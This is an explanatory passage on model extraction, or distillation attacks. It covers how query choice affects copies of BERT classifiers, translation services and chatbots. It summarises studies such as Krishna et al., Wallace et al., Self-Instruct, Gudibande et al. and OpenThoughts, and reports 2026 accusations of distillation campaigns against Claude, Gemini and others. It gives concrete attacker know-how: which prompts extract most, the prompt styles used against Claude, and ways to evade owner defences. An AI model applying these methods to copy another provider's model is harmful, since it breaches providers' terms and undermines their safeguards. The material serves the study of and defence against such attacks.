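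Pretrained weights mattered far more. Krishna and colleagues also trained a SQuAD surrogate without starting from a pretrained language model. It scored 79.5 with the original questions, 58.9 with Wikipedia text and 55.9 with random words. BERT had already learned how English works during pretraining, so it could learn the task even from queries that were close to nonsense.

### How many Wikipedia queries replace an original one?

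The next table compares copies made with Wikipedia text to models trained on the original examples with their true labels. The percentages in the headings show the number of examples or queries as a share of the victim's training set.

| Task | Original, 10% | Original, 20% | Wikipedia, 10% | Wikipedia, 100% | Wikipedia, 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
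| MNLI | 81.9% | 83.1% | 68.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| SQuAD | 84.1 | 86.6 | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| BoolQ | 63.3% | 64.6% | 62.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

On SQuAD, about five Wikipedia queries were as useful as one original example. On MNLI, even 3.9 million Wikipedia queries gave a worse model than 39,000 original pairs, so the ratio is above 100 to one. Sentiment is the easiest task to copy, and a model trained on 6,700 Wikipedia sentences scored within a point of one trained on the same number of film reviews. With more queries of the same kind, the copies stopped improving at just under 92%.

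Random words worked less well than Wikipedia text at every query budget, and the gap was wider at small budgets. With 6,700 queries, the copied sentiment classifier reached 75.9% accuracy using random words and 89.6% using Wikipedia sentences.

### When nonsense beats real sentences

Real sentences can nevertheless make worse queries than nonsense if the attacker combines them badly. Krishna and colleagues varied the way they made the MNLI pairs:

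| First text | Second text | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentence | A different Wikipedia sentence | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia sentence | The same words, shuffled | 56.1% |
| Wikipedia sentence | The same sentence, three words replaced | 76.0% |
| Random common words | The same words, three replaced | 76.3% |

Surrogates trained on pairs of unrelated Wikipedia sentences did 24 points worse than those trained on pairs of gibberish texts that differed by three words. The victim's output depends heavily on how many words the two texts share. It nearly always outputs "contradiction" or "neither" when they share few words, and usually "implies" when they share all of them. Replacing three words produces a mixture of all three labels.

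Entropy, the score that attackers use to pick uncertain images, also measures how much a set of labels can teach. If the three labels are equally common, each carries $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information. If 90% of queries get one label and the other two get 5% each, the figure falls to

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 2\times 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.57 \text{ bits}.$$

An attacker would then need almost three times as many queries to get the same amount of information. A set of photographs has the same defect if the victim labels almost all of them "frog".

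The form of the question had a similar effect on SQuAD. When the attacker used Wikipedia paragraphs and nonsense questions that began with a question word and ended with a question mark, the copy gave exactly the right answer 77.1% of the time. Without the question word and question mark, this fell to 69.6%. Replacing the Wikipedia paragraphs with the original SQuAD ones, but keeping the nonsense questions, raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 78.1%. Adding the question word and question mark therefore helped the attacker more than having the victim's own paragraphs.

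A victim's answers to nonsense queries are often arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random starting point. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement among the five was 96.9 on their training questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Queries on which the five agreed produced much better copies. Those queries were still nonsense, since people who tried to answer them matched the victims only 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 77% on real questions. An attacker with only one victim can't measure this agreement directly, but might be able to estimate it using several surrogates.

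An owner can exploit the difference by letting the victim model decline to answer. Krishna and colleagues trained a victim that could mark questions as unanswerable, and it did so for 97.2% of random-word queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries. On answerable questions, the victim scored 82.1, compared with 67.6 for the copy trained on Wikipedia queries and 26.6 for the copy trained on random-word queries. An attacker can discard the refusals but still pays for those queries.

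### Copying translation systems

Gibberish is harder to use as queries for a translation system, but real sentences work easily and are free and plentiful. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, first copied a German-to-English system they had trained on transcripts of TED talks. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation.

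| Attacker's sentences | Amount | BLEU on TED talks | Similarity to victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | same as victim | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| European Parliament debates | three times as many | 33.9 | 67.7 |

The victim scored 34.6, so changing the source of the sentences lowered the score by half a point and required more sentences. The last column gives the BLEU score between the copy's translations and the victim's, a measure of fidelity. Two systems trained separately on the same human translations scored 62.1, so both copies resembled the victim more closely than a system trained independently on the same data would.

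Parliamentary debates count as out-of-domain here, but they resemble TED talks much more than images of sofas resemble images of herons. Both are speech in full sentences, and they share most of their vocabulary and grammar. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for querying with in-domain text from a new source than for querying with unrelated text.

Wallace and colleagues copied the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran by sending each about 4.5 million sentences. The copies scored within 0.5 points of the originals on news articles and within 0.9 on TED talks. For Nepali to English, they sent about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from other web pages. The copy scored 22.0, against 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best published system. Good Nepali-English translations are scarce, so the victim model supplied translations that the attacker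 could not have bought cheaply, just as a victim model would supply labels to a clinic with unlabelled scans.

A model trained on the victim's translations also learned faster than one trained on human translations, probably because machine translations are simpler and more regular. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the English-to-German data could cost as little as $10. They must be assuming much cheaper access than Krishna and colleagues, who quote $2,000 for a million queries of 100 characters. At that price, 4.5 million queries would cost $9,000.

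### From one label to a long answer

A chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The attacker trains the surrogate to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. If $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,T_i}$ the victim's answer, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log S\big(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\big).$$

Surrogate language models are trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, using each token of the victim's answer as a hard label. A 500-token answer supplies 500 labels for one query, although many are easy to guess from the preceding words. Copies of translation systems are trained the same way.

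Unlike a translation system, a chatbot has no single task distribution $P$ on which to judge the copy. Strict fidelity doesn't work as a measure either, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt shared only about half their words. Researchers therefore test abilities such as arithmetic and programming separately, and training on a given set of prompts can improve one ability and worsen another.

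### Prompts written by a language model

An attacker with a few example prompts can ask a language model to write more. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, developed the best-known method, which plays the same part for text as Jacobian-based augmentation does for images:

1. People write 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. The program shows a language model eight instructions, six written by people and two by the model in earlier rounds, and the model writes new ones.
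3. The model writes an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and then writes an input to fit, since otherwise it tends to produce inputs that all have the same label.
4. The program discards instructions too similar to existing ones, adds the rest to the collection and returns to step 2.

The similarity test finds the longest series of words that two instructions share in the same order. If that series has $c$ words and the instructions have $a$ and $b$, the score is $2c/(a+b)$, and the program rejects any instruction that scores 0.7 or above. "Write a poem about a cat" and "Write a poem about a dog" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the program would reject the second. "Write a recipe for dog biscuits" shares only "write", "a" and "dog" with the dog poem instruction and scores 0.5, so it would pass.

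The 175 seed tasks grew into 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed. A language model is trained on text about many subjects, so it can introduce ones that no seed mentions, whereas altered photographs stay close to the originals. The generated examples also contain errors. Wang and colleagues checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a sensible task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

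When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the examples it had written, its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. Training it on about as many examples from an existing collection that people had assembled gave a score of 37.9. GPT-3 learned from its own answers, so this was not theft, but the same method becomes an extraction attack if a stronger model writes the answers. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the chatbot Alpaca was made this way, with new prompts from Self-Instruct and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

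### Broad conversations or narrow questions

Gudibande and colleagues compared two sets of prompts for copying ChatGPT. The broad set contained about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord servers. The researchers did not send these prompts to ChatGPT because other people had already published the answers.

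The narrow set imitated Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions such as who sang a particular song. The researchers had ChatGPT write both the queries and the answers. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from the test's validation data, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar pairs until they had 6,000.

They trained LLaMA models of two sizes on each set. The table gives the score on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT reached 31.

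| Surrogate | Before training | Broad set | Narrow set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The narrow prompts closed 64% of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, but the far larger broad set made both the larger and smaller models worse. Adding more broad data also did not improve results on tests of general knowledge or programming.

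Some of this difference probably comes from the form of the answers. The narrow set trains the surrogate to reply in a few words, as the test requires, while the broad set trains it to chat. And 6,000 questions can't contain most of the facts on the test, so the surrogate must have learned many of the answers before this training. Gudibande and colleagues similarly describe this kind of training as bringing out knowledge a model already has and adding little to it.

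People who rated the copies missed the problem, judging about 70% of the broad copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, the best-trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83%. An attacker who judges a copy by reading its answers can badly overestimate it, much as the attackers who used Stable Diffusion pictures did.

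### Questions that teach reasoning

Two years later, copies did learn to solve problems by training on answers that spell out the reasoning. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which questions work best for this training. The distillation was permitted, since the developers of the main teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, released the weights for others to use. The study is nonetheless the best controlled evidence on how the choice of prompts affects a copy.

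In each experiment, the researchers changed one step and kept the rest fixed. They collected 31,600 examples, had DeepSeek-R1 answer the questions, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and scored it on eight tests. They tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. The table shows the source with the highest overall average in each subject.

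| Questions | Programming tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 25.3 | 50.9 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 12.4 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
| Science | 11.9 | 50.9 | 43.2 |

A surrogate learned programming mainly from programming questions, and its programming score halved without them. But a surrogate learned science about as well from mathematics questions as from science questions. An attacker who wants one ability does not always need to send prompts about that ability, but has to find out by experiment when other prompts work.

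The source also mattered within a subject. The best and worst programming sources differed by 17.2 points on the overall average. Whether people or a model wrote the questions made no consistent difference. In mathematics, for example, a model-written collection scored 58.8 and a human-written one 58.5.

Mixing many programming sources lowered the overall average. With the number of examples fixed, it was 39.9 for the best source alone, 41.3 for the best two, 37.0 for the best eight and 36.4 for the best 16. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of quality and diversity, because each added source ranked lower than those already included, so mixing 16 equally good sources might have helped.

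Selecting questions within a source helped more than it usually did for photographs. The researchers asked a cheaper model to rate the difficulty of each programming question and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which a cheaper model gave the longest answers. Compared with random selection, these methods gained about six points in programming and four in mathematics. An attacker could use them without sending the victim any extra queries.

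Repeating a question can be useful with a chatbot because it writes a new answer each time. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same photograph the same label, so a second query is wasted. On science questions, a model trained on 31,600 different answers did as well with 16 answers per question as with one (an average of 36.2 against 35.0, with duplicate questions removed and standard errors of about half a point). The attacker therefore needs only about 2,000 questions for that many answers, but the number of queries stays the same.

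Wrong answers in the training data did little damage. The researchers collected twice as many mathematics answers as they needed and tried several ways of picking the better half. None beat picking at random, and using a GPT model to check the answers scored 1.6 points lower. QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several tests. Its students scored 1.9 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's in programming and 2.6 points higher in mathematics.

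The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics. Over four generations of the project, the dataset grew from 17,000 examples, and the student's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 14.3% to 69.0%. Gudibande and colleagues had found almost no gain from more data. The newer students started from a better model and learned from written-out reasoning, and either could explain the different result. In the last step, the score on the 2025 competition rose from 38.7% to 53.3% while the data grew by only a fifth, so better questions and a better teacher evidently contributed a lot.

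### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

Companies that sell access to their models usually forbid customers to train competitors on the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others had done so anyway. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the legal news site Lawfare. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its model Claude:

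| Accused company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | use of software tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and use of tools over many steps |

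Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It describes several kinds of prompt. One told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning", and Claude received variations of it tens of thousands of times. Others gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that might have led to it. A third kind asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which gives the attacker scores to use as rewards in training. Some campaigns also collected new tasks for training the copy.

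These prompts fit the controlled evidence fairly well, since they are narrow and repetitive and ask for visible reasoning. The same features make them conspicuous. A single such prompt looks harmless, but Anthropic says it recognises a campaign by the volume, repetition and coordination between accounts. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

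In an April memo, the White House accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to "extract capabilities from American AI models", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

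In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, along with the four companies already mentioned. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and listed abilities ranging from legal work and creative writing to software engineering and customer service. They also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

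The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both, so the advisory is either wrong on this point or refers to later versions.

China's government responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). This response neither confirms nor refutes the accusations. A commentator quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said such beliefs now shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

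Every volume given here comes from an accuser, and even accurate volumes would not show how much the exchanges affected the accused companies' models. Not every exchange becomes training data. The agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude for its own programming work, and Anthropic says that resellers mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests. No one has published a comparison between a model trained with the answers and the same model trained without them. A Chinese model may do well at programming because it was trained on Claude's answers, its developers' own data or public datasets like those of Guha and colleagues.

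The experiments suggest that the volumes are large enough to matter. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek exceed the 114,000 examples in the second generation of OpenThoughts data, which doubled the student's AIME score, and MiniMax's alleged 13 million are more than ten times the final OpenThoughts set. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure the length of the answers or the quality of the prompts, and the choice of prompts alone changed scores by 17 points in the OpenThoughts tests.

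In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. How much this harms the copies depends on what the attackers wanted. With 90% fewer Wikipedia queries, Krishna and colleagues' sentiment copy scored less than two points lower, while their SQuAD copy scored almost 14 points lower. A campaign of 13 million exchanges that lost 90% of its answers would still collect 1.3 million, slightly more than the final OpenThoughts set contains. Attackers can also avoid querying the victim by buying conversations from third parties, which Martindale considers harder to stop than direct attacks. The broad set that Gudibande and colleagues assembled in 2023 shows how easily such data can accumulate in public, though models trained on it copied only ChatGPT's style well.
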